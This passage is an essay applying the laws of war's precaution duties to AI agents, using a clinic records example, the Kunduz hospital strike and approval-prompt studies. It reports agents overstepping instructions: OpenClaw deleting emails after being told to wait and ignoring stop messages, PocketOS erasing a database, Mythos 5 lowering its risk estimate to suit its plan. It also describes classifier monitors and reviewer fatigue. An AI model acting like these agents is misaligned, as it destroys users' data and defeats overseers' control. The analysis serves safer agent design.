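A stricter reading of feasibility limits which military disadvantages count. When states adopted the Protocol, some said that feasibility covers everything relevant to the success of military operations, and Kwik and colleagues describe it the same way. In its 1987 commentary on the Protocol, the ICRC called this too broad, because an attacker could appeal to military success in general and neglect the duty to civilians. A drone crew that skips a second look because the drone is almost out of fuel can point to a disadvantage in that particular attack. On the stricter reading, the commanders who reportedly bypassed the update notices before the Minab strike for "expediency" would have to show what disadvantage a delay would have caused in that strike, and general pressure to produce targets quickly would not be enough.

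### The Hand formula

American negligence law has a well-known formula for a similar comparison. In 1947, in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, Judge Learned Hand considered a barge that had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while nobody was on board. Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the loss if it did (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is careless if

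B < P × L

Here B stands for burden, not benefit as in the clinic's earlier threshold formula. Suppose removing a duplicate is worth $10 to the clinic and losing a patient's only record does $5,000 of harm, which keeps the earlier ratio of 1 to 500. A telephone call costs $5 of a receptionist's time and always settles whether the record is a duplicate. About a third of the flags are wrong, so deleting a flagged record without calling causes expected harm of about $1,650, and the clinic would be careless not to call. If an identity lookup first clears most of the mistaken flags, about one in 20 of those remaining is wrong. The expected harm is then about $240, still far more than the $5 call. The clinic could reasonably delete without calling only if the chance of a mistake fell below one in 1,000.

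Under the formula, a precaution is worth only the harm it would prevent, so a $5 check that rereads the same three fields is worth almost nothing.

Wolf's comparison has the same structure, but Hand's requires a single unit for burdens and losses, and someone has to supply the numbers. *Operational Agency* (2026) suggests that an AI system's own risk assessments could supply P and L, which would replace speculation with evidence. These assessments seem useful for finding out afterwards what a developer could have known. They are a poor way to decide whether to act, because an agent can lower P to suit its plan, as Mythos 5 did when it cut its estimate from 5% to 1 or 2%.

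L is also open to manipulation. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that scholars dispute this definition of negligence, and that developers might argue that the benefits of agents are so large that even serious risks look small. They may also say that nobody could have predicted the harm. A deployer who counts an agent's predicted benefits in the calculation should have to count its predicted mistakes too, and put the same effort into predicting them.

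### Checks that cost seconds

A soldier who wants a better look at a building may have to move closer to people who are shooting at him, while an agent only has to open another file. If an identity lookup takes two seconds, the clinic's agent can look up all 296 flagged patients in about ten minutes. That delay is negligible on either Wolf's or Hand's test compared with the loss of a patient's only record. Many checks that would be too much to expect of a soldier are therefore feasible for an agent.

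Preparation usually takes the most effort. An engineer may need two weeks to connect the agent to the identity register, and a clinic that first considers this on the morning of the clean-up might call the lookup infeasible. A platoon that comes under fire can justifiably make that claim about better intelligence, because it can't build a new intelligence system that afternoon. The clinic, however, chose when to start the clean-up and could have waited, and the work of connecting the register would also serve every later task. For a deployer, "the circumstances at the time" should therefore include the time when it set up the agent.

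### Is an agent's speed an excuse?

The PocketOS agent erased the company's database in nine seconds, so nobody could have stepped in once it started. The ICRC considered a similar problem in its October 2025 position paper on autonomous weapons. Some of these weapons select and strike targets too fast for a person to intervene, and some make it impossible to warn civilians.

The ICRC holds that using an autonomous weapon does not by itself excuse an attacker from taking a feasible precaution, including one that would have been feasible with a different weapon or method. If a slower weapon would let a person prevent civilian harm, the rules may require the attacker to use it. They may also require an attacker choosing between two autonomous weapons to use the one that a person can quickly switch off. The ICRC also says that technical safeguards, such as a mechanism that deactivates the weapon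 after a set time, do not satisfy the duty by themselves.

The case for treating an agent's speed the same way is strong. The deployer decides to let the agent act without a pause and gets most of the benefit from the time saved, while a third party bears much of the risk. The clinic could have told its agent to prepare a list and wait until the next morning. If the clinic says that the agent acted too fast to stop, it still has to justify choosing that method by what it gained, which was little more than finishing a tidy-up by lunchtime.

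Agents are sometimes used because they are fast. A bank's agent that freezes a card during a fraud, or disconnects an infected computer before the infection spreads, protects people by acting within seconds. The ICRC's position allows this, because a slower method isn't a feasible alternative if it lets the harm happen.

Deployers can also weaken oversight by running too many agents at once. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents produce more activity than their supervisors can examine and review becomes a reflex, possibly long before anything visibly fails. If one receptionist has to supervise 50 agents and misses a bad deletion, that is a predictable result of the staffing. The deployer can't rely on her review as a precaution while giving her more work than she can examine.

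### What people do with approval requests

Coding agents provide the best evidence about human review. For a long time, their standard precaution was to ask the user to approve each command or file change. Claude Code users approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most requests are harmless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work, so they are evidently willing to object to some kinds of request.

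To find out what users miss, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which it never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

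Those testers were working in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so developers may do better on their own projects. Developers' own accounts are only partly reassuring. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Among the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. About three-quarters said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of using a faster tool.

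People sometimes pay less attention on purpose. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) adjusted their supervision to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI, which is sensible if they judge the stakes correctly. At other times, their supervision lapsed without their noticing. A user judging the stakes will also naturally think of his own project before the people whose data is in it, who don't see the prompt.

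Even an attentive reviewer may not learn enough from an approval prompt. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. They found that prompts show the command but not its effect on the files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 of the reports, and uninformative prompts were a factor in 31. Of the reports that made clear whether the victim could recover from the harm, 40% involved permanent loss. People are more likely to report disasters than near misses, so this is not the rate for agents in general.

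More approval prompts can even make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion using a model of a reviewer who tires, not an experiment on people. Anthropic's figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose an agent asks for approval 300 times and makes one dangerous request late in the session. The reviewer has about a 5% chance of catching it. If a filter instead passes only the five most suspicious requests to the reviewer, but misses half of all dangerous ones, the reviewer stays fresh and catches 17% of the dangerous requests they see. The overall chance is then 8.5%, which is still very low but better than without the filter.

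### What replaced blanket prompting

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* states that current versions now start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan. In this mode, a second model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. It is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. When an action is blocked, the agent tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software returns to ordinary permission prompts.

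In the study with the 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that the classifier had allowed, so the two together would have caught 943. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used auto mode for safer work.

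Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that Article 57 prescribes an analysis but does not require a human to perform it. On that view, software could eventually take over the analysis if it does it better than people do. Anthropic's results make this more plausible for routine commands. They do not answer the ICRC's objection, which is about who determines that an attack is lawful and remains accountable for it, however accurate the software is.

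Anthropic tested whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user who clicks through prompts. That was a reasonable test for a company replacing those prompts, but it is a low standard for protecting third parties. Common practice does not settle what is feasible. In a 1932 case about tugs that lost their barges in a storm, Hand held the tugs' owners responsible for not providing working radios that could receive the forecast, although few owners in the trade did so. The classifier missed 116 of 1,053 plainly dangerous commands, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

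Deleting patients' records is a change of that kind, so the attention a classifier saves should go to changes like this. A person can also do more than approve or reject one command. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that major agent platforms are moving towards reviews of whole plans, warnings about irreversible actions, and ways for a person to edit a proposed action or redirect the agent during a task. Salerno and colleagues want prompts to show whether the user can reverse the action. They also advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the user may just be tired.

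Having users write rules in advance may not be a good way to avoid prompts. In an experiment by Yan, summarised by Salerno and colleagues, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. The policies that users wrote themselves blocked less overreach than either approval of each action or automated review. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", so they still had to decide when those actions came up. A human then explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

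### The less harmful means

Choosing the less harmful means, as Article 57 requires, can reduce the need for human attention, because people don't need to review an action carefully when a mistake would do little damage.

Kwik and colleagues wrote formulas for this duty and for the choice among targets. As in their proportionality test, IH is incidental harm and MA is military advantage. When two targets offer a similar advantage, the attacker compares the harm alone:

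if MA₁ ≈ MA₂ and IH₁ < IH₂, choose target 1

Two ways of attacking may offer quite different advantages, so for the choice of means they compare ratios. Option y passes only if

IH_y / MA_y < IH_x / MA_x, for every other option x

Suppose option A causes 10 units of harm and brings 100 units of advantage, while option B causes 2 units of harm and brings 15. The formula minimises harm per unit of advantage, which is 0.10 for A and about 0.13 for B, so it selects A even though A does five times as much harm. The treaty, however, requires attackers to minimise the harm itself.

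The formula's rationale, as Kwik and colleagues explain, is that commanders may reject a less harmful option if it sacrifices too much advantage, and B gives up 85 of A's 100 units. Whether that is too much depends on how much weight civilian harm is given. B causes 8 fewer units of harm, so it is the better choice if each of those units matters more than about 10.6 units of advantage. The ratio doesn't include this weight. It can also fail in the other direction, because an option that harms nobody and achieves almost nothing has a ratio of zero and so ranks above one that does trivial harm and achieves everything.

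Their proposed system has separate filters for harm, proportionality and the commander's goals, and an option must pass them all. Because the ratio test compares every available option, including those that would fail to achieve the goal, a useless option can win it and then fail the test of goals. No option would survive, even if another one was lawful and effective. A simpler rule avoids these problems by putting the goal first:

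choose the option with the smallest IH, among those with MA ≥ m

where m is the advantage that the task requires. If 15 units are enough, the rule selects B. If the task requires 50, it selects A, provided that A is proportionate.

The difference matters for agents because a larger action can have a lower error ratio even when it causes more errors. An agent that emails a notice to 10,000 people and sends ten copies to the wrong address makes one error per 1,000 messages. If it emails only the 100 people who need the notice and makes one error, its ratio is ten times higher, but it exposes one person's information instead of ten people's.

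A weakness of the goal-first rule is that it depends on who sets m. If the clinic's manager defines the goal as "200 records deleted", only deletion achieves it, but if the goal is for staff to stop finding two files for one patient, moving one file to an archive also achieves it. Deployers should therefore describe the result they need and leave the method open. Otherwise the instruction may rule out gentler means before the agent considers them.

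### Archives, dry runs and small batches

In law, this duty concerns harm to people near a lawful target. For an agent, it makes sense to apply it to mistaken targets too, because many irreversible actions have a less damaging alternative. Archiving the wrong record, for example, does much less damage than deleting it.

| Action | Gentler version | Cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
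| Deleting a record | Moving it to an archive | Storage; personal data kept for longer | A doctor misses an allergy while the record is out of sight |
| Sending an email | Saving a draft, or sending after a delay | Some hours | The person who checks the draft overlooks a wrong address |
| Paying an invoice | Scheduling the payment for the next day | Possibly a late fee | Nobody looks at the schedule |
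| Publishing a page | Sharing a private preview | A slower launch | Someone forwards the link |

In the clinic example, suppose archiving a record instead of deleting it cuts the harm of a mistake from 500 to 1, while a correct decision still brings a benefit of 1. By the earlier threshold formula, the agent needs to be only 50% sure that a record is a duplicate, instead of 99.8%. The flagged records, which are 67% likely to be duplicates, now meet the threshold. Archiving one has an expected value of about +0.34, compared with −165 for permanently deleting it.

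Archiving also changes how much checking the clinic owes. In the dollar version of the example, the loss from a mistake falls from $5,000 to $10, so the expected harm of acting on a flagged record is about $3.30, too little to justify a $5 telephone call. The identity lookup would still prevent about $3 of harm per record for two seconds of computing, so the agent should make it. Archiving saves the staff almost 25 hours of calls, and the clinic can use that time where a mistake would be permanent.

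A harm of 1 is realistic only if doctors can still find the archived file, so it should appear in searches, with a note that it may belong to a different patient. Archiving is the wrong choice for a patient who has asked the clinic to erase her data, because keeping the data is what harms her.

A dry run, in which the agent lists what it would do without doing it, takes almost no effort. It is especially useful for catching actions that would affect far more than anyone intended. If the manager expects about 200 duplicates and the list has 296, the manager can tell from the number alone that something is wrong. But a dry run will not reveal the twins unless somebody examines that pair.

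The agent can start with a small batch of perhaps 20 records and wait while staff check the results. At the original error rate, about seven of those 20 would be wrong, so staff would almost certainly notice the problem before the agent acted on the other 276. But if the agent has permanently deleted the first 20, about seven patients have already lost their records. The agent should therefore archive the first batch instead of deleting it, and staff need to check it actively, since a patient may not notice a missing file for months.

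Narrow permissions limit the damage when every other precaution fails. The clinic could give its agent a tool that archives records but can't delete them, accepts only records on the approved list, and stops after 20 in a day. But the limits have to suit the task, or people will remove them. Zhong and colleagues describe a user of the coding agent Cursor who turned off its delete protection so the agent could clean up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

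YoloFS, a proposed system, makes the gentler means automatic. It holds an agent's file changes in a separate area, where the agent can inspect and undo them, and leaves the originals alone until the user accepts the result. The agent can't make the changes final. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked like part of the task, but the user could still reject them at the end. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded about 99% of the time, as often as without the system, and needed fewer responses from the user. The system can't take back a secret that the agent has already read, so it asks for permission before sensitive files are opened. It covers only files, so it wouldn't protect against a mistaken email or payment.

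If changes that were held back eventually become final, holding them back has only postponed the hard decision. Suppose the clinic's archive erases its contents after a year, and during that year 60% of the patients whose records the agent archived by mistake visit the clinic and have their files restored. If the agent used the identity lookup, it archived about ten distinct records by mistake, and about four would remain among some 200 files when the archive is erased. That is 2%, ten times the error rate that the 99.8% threshold allows, so the clinic should switch off the automatic erasure.

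## Warning, suspending and cancelling

If the clinic's archive keeps a wrongly removed record for a year, the patient has a year to object. But she can object only if she knows about the removal, and her objection helps only if it reaches someone who can stop the erasure. Article 57 sets similar duties for attacks, requiring that civilians be warned beforehand and that an attack be called off if it turns out to be a mistake. Both duties still apply after an attack has passed every earlier check.

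### The duty to call off an attack

The duty to cancel or suspend an attack applies once it "becomes apparent" that the target is wrong or the harm excessive. It can fall on anyone involved, from the general who approved the attack to the operator watching a screen. Often the person who learns of the mistake doesn't control the weapon, so fulfilling the duty depends on how quickly they can reach the person who does.

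"Becomes apparent" naturally suggests a standard lower than certainty. A pilot who sees children in the yard of a supposed barracks does not have to confirm that it is a school before suspending the attack. But the phrase leaves a loophole, since an attacker who has stopped looking is unlikely to see anything that would trigger the duty. The ICRC closes it by requiring commanders to use information from all sources reasonably available to them, and to keep collecting and analysing it up to the launch and, where feasible, during the attack.

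The ICRC holds that advance instructions, such as a commander's order not to fire if the crew sees civilians, are not sufficient on their own. It cites the continuing duty to cancel as evidence. If orders given beforehand were enough, the law would not need a duty that lasts throughout the attack. Advance instructions are also limited in practice, because they cover only what their author foresaw and work only if the recipient remembers them and recognises the situation they describe.

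A serious reason to check is enough for a commander to suspend an attack, but he needs to be fairly sure that the attack is a mistake before he cancels it for good.

### The duty to warn

Article 57 requires effective advance warning, which means the warning has to reach people while they can still act on it. The exception for circumstances that do not permit a warning mainly protects surprise, because fighters who hear that an attack is coming can leave or prepare an ambush. But Queguiner argues in the International Review of the Red Cross that the rules on precautions are binding obligations, not just encouragement of good practice. An attacker who gives no warning therefore needs a reason based on the circumstances of that attack.

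A warning also doesn't release the attacker from the other duties, since civilians who cannot or will not leave are still civilians. Hospitals have further protection. If fighters misuse a hospital to harm their enemy, it loses its protection only after the attacker has given a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, and the fighters have ignored it.

Few AI agents need to act without warning. A bank's agent should freeze a stolen card without alerting the thief first, but an agent tidying a clinic's database has no such reason to skip the warning.

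### The hospital in Kunduz

In the early hours of 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship, an aircraft that circles its target while firing, attacked a trauma hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) ran the hospital, which had 105 patients that night. According to MSF, the attack killed 42 people, including 14 of its staff.

The crew was trying to hit a Taliban-controlled building about 400 metres from the hospital. According to U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, nobody in the aircraft or the ground force it was supporting knew that the aircraft was firing on a hospital. The hospital was on the military's no-strike list, with the correct coordinates, but the crew had no ready access to the list.

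The US Department of Defense's *Lessons Learned Vignette* describes how much doubt there was beforehand. After the crew moved away to avoid a missile, the aircraft's sensors placed the target's coordinates in an open field. The crew then looked for a building that matched a vague description. They watched the hospital for over an hour and saw several people walking around, none of whom appeared to be armed. They repeatedly asked the controller, the soldier on the ground directing the aircraft, to confirm the target. He did so each time, but the crew did not know that he could not see the building.

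MSF (2015) published a log of the calls and texts from its staff during the attack. Some went to Resolute Support, the NATO-led mission in Afghanistan.

| Local time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2.08 | The aircraft starts firing | U.S. Central Command |
| 2.19 | MSF's office in Kabul telephones Resolute Support | MSF |
| 2.32 | MSF's New York office calls a contact at the Department of Defense in Washington, and its Kabul office tells a UN liaison | MSF |
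| 2.38 | The ground commander halts the strike | U.S. Central Command |
| 2.52 | Resolute Support texts that it still does not know what happened | MSF |
| 2.56 | MSF texts Resolute Support, insisting that the strikes stop | MSF |
| 2.59 | Resolute Support answers, "I'll do my best, praying for you all" | MSF |
| 3.00 to 3.13 | The strikes end | MSF |

The two sides disagree about when the firing stopped. If the American time is right, it continued for 19 minutes after the first call, and the people answering MSF's messages did not know it had stopped. If MSF is right, it continued for 41 to 54 minutes after that call.

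The first call went to people who could not stop the aircraft themselves. According to the US Department of Defense, a report reached the command element 12 minutes after the firing began and took about 20 minutes to verify. The command element then contacted the ground force, whose controller radioed the aircraft to cease fire. A failed satellite link had already cut off the aircraft's video and its connection to the military chat system. It was also unclear at first who was hitting the hospital. The ground force believed its aircraft was firing at a different building, so a report about a hospital did not obviously concern it.

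In an earlier American account, reported by The Washington Times (2015), General John Campbell said in November 2015 that headquarters had both the target's coordinates and the no-strike list but did not notice that they matched. Headquarters took 17 minutes after MSF's call to realise the mistake, and by then the gunship had stopped firing. If this account is right, the warning did not save anyone. MSF was still asking about the calls and warnings made during the strike after the full investigation came out in 2016.

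Headquarters could have suspended the strike first and verified the report afterwards. The military has a reasonable argument for verifying such reports, since an enemy could phone in a false one and soldiers under fire may depend on the aircraft. But this caller was a known organisation that had sent the hospital's coordinates four days earlier and received confirmation from the Americans. A pause would have given up some minutes of fire on a building where the crew had seen no weapons. U.S. Central Command itself judged that several of its personnel took inadequate steps in this period.

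Even if the attackers had given advance warning, it would probably not have helped, because they would have warned people near the building they thought they were attacking, 400 metres away. The clinic's agent could make the same mistake. If it believes that two files describe one patient, it will send only one notice, under one name. It should contact the person named in each file separately.

### What the ICRC asks of autonomous weapons

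People controlled the guns throughout the attack at Kunduz. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, may select its target long after anyone last looked at the area, and the ICRC warns that changes in the area after that can invalidate the user's legal assessment. The risk grows with the size of the area, the length of the operation and the speed at which conditions change.

The ICRC wants designers to build autonomous weapons so that users can monitor the circumstances, intervene and deactivate the weapon in time. A weapon that does not allow this must have an effective mechanism to destroy or neutralise itself, plus a backup that deactivates it once it no longer serves its military purpose. The ICRC also recommends a treaty that would limit how long, where and at what scale armed forces may use autonomous weapons, and would allow their use only in situations with no civilians present.

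Parts of these recommendations have a precedent from 1907, when states agreed that naval contact mines must become harmless if the user loses control of them. Other parts match current practice, since human operators supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene. Landmines are the exception, and their history is the main reason to take the recommendations seriously.

Even so, the ICRC holds that such features do not in themselves fulfil the duty. A timer that disarms a weapon after an hour does not protect a family that drives into the area after ten minutes. Somebody has to set the time limit with that risk in mind, watch the area, and switch the weapon off if civilians enter. The same applies to an agent whose access to the clinic's database expires at noon. The expiry limits the damage, but it doesn't prevent a mistaken deletion at 11.30.

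### The OpenClaw emails

OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, had worked well for weeks sorting a test inbox for Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. In February 2026 she connected it to her real inbox, which was much larger. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and "don't action until I tell you to" (SmarterArticles, *AI Agents Overstep One in Five*, 2026).

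The agent began deleting emails anyway. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue said that the agent had lost the instruction during context compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, so when the record of a task grows too long, the software replaces earlier parts with a summary. A summary of hundreds of emails can easily omit one sentence about waiting for approval.

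Yue messaged the agent to stop, but it continued. A screenshot in Willison (2026) includes a command labelled "Nuclear option", meant to trash every email in the inbox older than 15 February that was not on a list to keep. Yue wrote that she couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini, the small desktop computer that hosted it. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes a message in which she told the agent that it stopped only when she killed all the processes there.

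The agent later replied that it remembered the instruction and had violated it. This is hard to reconcile with the explanation that the instruction was lost, but the reply is weak evidence, like the PocketOS agent's, and Yue's reminder would have returned the rule to the model's context. Whether the instruction was lost or was remembered and violated, the incident supports the ICRC's point about advance instructions.

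Her instruction was clear and she was watching, but she had no way to stop the model that did not depend on the model itself. A chat message is just more input to the model, which may ignore it or not receive it until a run of commands has finished. Killing the process works because it leaves the model with no means of acting. Some models stop by themselves, as Anthropic's research model did when it recognised a company as real, but Mythos 5 carried on despite similar signs.

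Agents also break instructions that have not been lost. SmarterArticles summarises an October 2026 study by Zhiping Zhang and colleagues, who gave four recent models everyday tasks that each had an authorised and an unauthorised route. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the combination of model and software. Setting the models to reason for longer made no reliable difference. The researchers built the tasks around situations known to lead agents to overstep, so the rate in ordinary use may be much lower.

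### Notice and delay

The two duties suggest that an agent should be designed to notify the people affected, wait, then check again just before acting, provide a stop that works, and make sure that stopping leaves things in a safe state.

A notice is useful only if there is time to act on it. Let W be the time between the notice and the execution moment. An objection can prevent the action only if

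t(notice) + t(check) + t(halt) < W

where the three terms are the time people take to see the notice and object, the time someone takes to check the objection, and the time the system takes to stop. At Kunduz W was zero, so MSF's calls could at best shorten the attack. By the American figures, the first term was 11 minutes and the other two together were 19.

At the clinic, a patient may take five days to answer a text message and a receptionist may take a day to look into the reply, so ten days would be a sensible delay before the archive erases anything. By the end of the year, about four wrongly archived records would remain among some 200. If 70% of the patients affected answer a text before the erasure, about one would be left. That is roughly 0.6%, three times the error rate that the 99.8% threshold allows, so the clinic should not treat silence as consent. The real figure may be worse,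 because people who rarely visit the clinic may also be less likely to answer its messages.

The notice can also do harm, because nobody can take back what it discloses. A text to a shared family phone, for example, may reveal that someone is a patient. The notice should therefore ask the patient to contact the clinic about her file, without naming the other patient or describing any treatment. It should also include a reference number for the agent's task, so that the receptionist who takes the call can find the right task immediately. At Kunduz, the caller knew which building was under attack but could not tell the Americans which of their operations was responsible.

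The delay has to come before the action, because some actions finish before anyone can respond. The PocketOS agent deleted the company's database in nine seconds. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. An agent that fast could make almost four such deletions in that time, and the 35 seconds start only after somebody has noticed the problem and given the order. OpenAI was describing its own systems, while PocketOS was using a commercial coding tool, so the comparison doesn't show that OpenAI's stop is too slow for its purpose. It shows only why a deployer cannot rely on even a fast stop in place of a delay.

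The service that carries out the action should enforce the delay. If the company hosting a database holds every request to delete a volume for 48 hours, an agent can't skip the wait by deciding that the case is urgent. A deployer can reserve the delay for actions that are irreversible or hard to recover from, with an exception for emergencies such as the stolen card.

A delay also makes the agent's information older, which is why the ICRC wants autonomous weapons to operate only briefly. When the wait ends, the agent should therefore check that the record has not changed, that there are no new objections, and that the manager's approval still stands. Otherwise a patient who objected on the third day could still lose her record on the tenth.

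### A stop that works

Whoever first hears of a problem should be able to pause the agent. In the clinic that is probably the receptionist, who may not know how the agent works or which computer it runs on. She needs a button on her own screen or phone, and it has to work whatever the model does. The simplest way is to revoke the agent's access to the database, so that every later call fails. The button must also pause any other agents the first one has started and any queued jobs.

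Pausing should take less evidence than resuming. If a patient telephones to say the clinic has lost her file, the receptionist can pause the task at once and check her story afterwards. If she is wrong, the clinic loses perhaps half an hour of tidying. It is sensible to guard against nuisance calls, for example by letting a single patient's objection freeze only her own records. Several objections on the same morning should pause the whole task.

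The clinic also has to test the button. Yue's agent had worked well for weeks on the test inbox, so she may never have had a reason to check whether she could stop it from her phone. Staff could start a harmless task on a test copy of the database, press the button halfway through, and time how long the calls continue.

### Stopping halfway

Stopping an action partway can also cause harm. Suppose the agent merges duplicate patient files instead of deleting them, and is moving a patient's allergies from one file to the other. It has removed them from the first file but not yet added them to the second when a message arrives saying that the files may belong to twins. If the agent stops now, a doctor could open either file and find no allergies. If it finishes and the files do belong to twins, one girl's allergies end up in her sister's record.

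Let q be the chance that the merge is a mistake. As before, a wrong result does harm of 500 and a correct one brings a benefit of 1. Suppose that stopping halfway does harm of 20, because staff need a day to repair the files. Stopping is then better than finishing only if

(1 − q) × 1 − q × 500 < −20

which means that q must be above about 4%. Before the agent has touched either file, holding back costs nothing except the lost benefit, and a chance of about 0.2% is enough. The same doubt can therefore be a good reason not to start and a bad reason to stop.

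Anthropic's constitution for Claude takes this into account. It asks Claude to raise concerns before starting a task, where possible, instead of abandoning it partway, because an incomplete action can do more harm than either finishing or never starting. This is good advice for doubts the agent could have had at the start, but it can't help with facts that emerge later, which are the reason Article 57 includes a duty to cancel. An agent might also misuse the advice, since a model inclined to complete its task can nearly always find some harm in leaving it unfinished.

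The designer can remove much of the problem by changing the order of the steps. If the agent copies the allergies to the second file, confirms that they have arrived, and archives the first file last, a stop at any point leaves both files readable. At worst, one of them has some extra entries, which staff can identify if the agent labels them. Many databases can also treat a group of changes as a single transaction and automatically restore the earlier state if the agent stops before all of them are complete.

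Rolling back a transaction can't undo actions outside the database. If the agent has told 400 of 1,000 patients that the clinic is moving to a new address, it can't recall those messages, and if it stops there, the other 600 may go to the old building. The deployer should decide before such a task starts where the agent may stop and who takes over if it does. The agent could first message only the patients with appointments that week, then wait for a person to confirm before it messages the next group. If the new address turns out to be wrong, staff only have to telephone that week's patients.

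## Who owes the duty and who answers for a breach

If the clinic's agent destroys a twin's only record, the manager, the clinic and the developer could each have taken a precaution that might have saved it, but each can blame someone else. The manager only asked for the duplicates to be deleted, the clinic relied on the model's judgement, and the developer never advised anyone to run the model without a backup.

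Armies have the same difficulty on a larger scale, because dozens of people may "plan or decide upon" a single air strike, in the words of Article 57.

### Those who plan or decide

The phrase worried some of the governments that negotiated the Protocol. Jensen recounts that the Swiss delegation found it ambiguous and complained that it might burden junior soldiers with responsibility that belonged to their superiors. Most delegations still wanted one provision to cover every situation, including close combat, where a junior officer may have to decide alone. The ICRC concluded in its 1987 commentary that the high command must therefore train low-ranking personnel to decide correctly.

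Jensen also uses the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof's example of an F-16 pilot who attacks in bad weather and can't see the target. A planning team that included a lawyer has approved the attack, the aircraft's computer suggests when to release the weapon, and the weapon steers itself. The pilot never gathers intelligence or analyses the law. Jensen infers that the duty extends to everyone who shaped the attack, including the people who develop, review and approve the weapons, and that this leaves "no accountability gap".

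Spreading a duty over many people ensures that somebody owes it, but they may all fail to carry it out. Before the Minab strike, an analyst had reportedly noted the problem with the school in 2019, but the people choosing targets never received the note.

*Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a study by Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023) for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), quotes the American government's more practical suggestion that different people in a command carry out different precautions. The commander who can direct the resources a precaution needs might decide whether it is feasible. This gives responsibility to the person who has control, which is also a sensible starting point for a clinic and its suppliers.

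### Can people discharge the duty through a machine?

Jensen reads Article 57 as not requiring a human to do the analysis, and argues that machines can do it. In Jensen's view, the legal standard should be the "best application possible", even if a machine achieves it. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's top lawyer, took a similar position in 2019, saying that human control can be useful but should not be "an end in itself".

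The argument is conditional, because Jensen accepts that machines lacked humanlike judgement when writing in 2020, and that a state may not field a weapon that cannot apply the rules. For example, the weapon must be able to cancel an attack when new evidence arrives from outside or from its own sensors. Reviewers would have to test for this before the weapon entered service.

The ICRC leaves the legal judgement to people. In a 2019 passage that Jensen quotes, it adds that the design and use of AI systems must enable combatants to make that judgement. Jensen also quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who raises the technical objection that a system that learns from examples needs somebody to label each one precisely. But the law may use terms such as "excessive" because they are vague, so that others can later challenge a commander's decision and make the commander defend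 it.

To find out how much the two camps share, Bruun and colleagues reviewed governments' submissions to international talks and held a workshop with 27 legal experts in Stockholm in November 2022. Nobody seriously disputed that the law binds states and people, not machines. Governments also seemed to agree that people may use autonomous functions to help them meet their obligations, but only up to a point. Participants gave four reasons for a limit:

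- Some rules, including Article 57, address people explicitly.
- Nobody can hold a machine accountable.
- Some judgements depend on context and values that technical indicators cannot capture.
- Unlimited reliance would conflict with the Martens Clause, a provision that appeals to "the principles of humanity" and public conscience.

They disagreed about where the limit lies. The United States and the United Kingdom accept heavy reliance and would allow people to make their judgement well before the weapon strikes. Others want that judgement made close to the time of the attack. Because the workshop's rules kept speakers anonymous, the study is better evidence of the range of opinion than of how many governments hold each view.

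Governments have not settled the matter by treaty either. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the November 2026 review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons, failed to open negotiations after Russia rejected the word "negotiate". States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding.

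Most workshop participants thought that engineers could program a weapon to hold back in doubtful cases, as an extra safeguard, but that the program should not replace a person's assessment. Software could then stop an attack by itself but not approve one. The clinic could apply the same rule by letting its delete tool refuse to delete any record, while requiring a person to approve the deletion of any file that might be a patient's only one.

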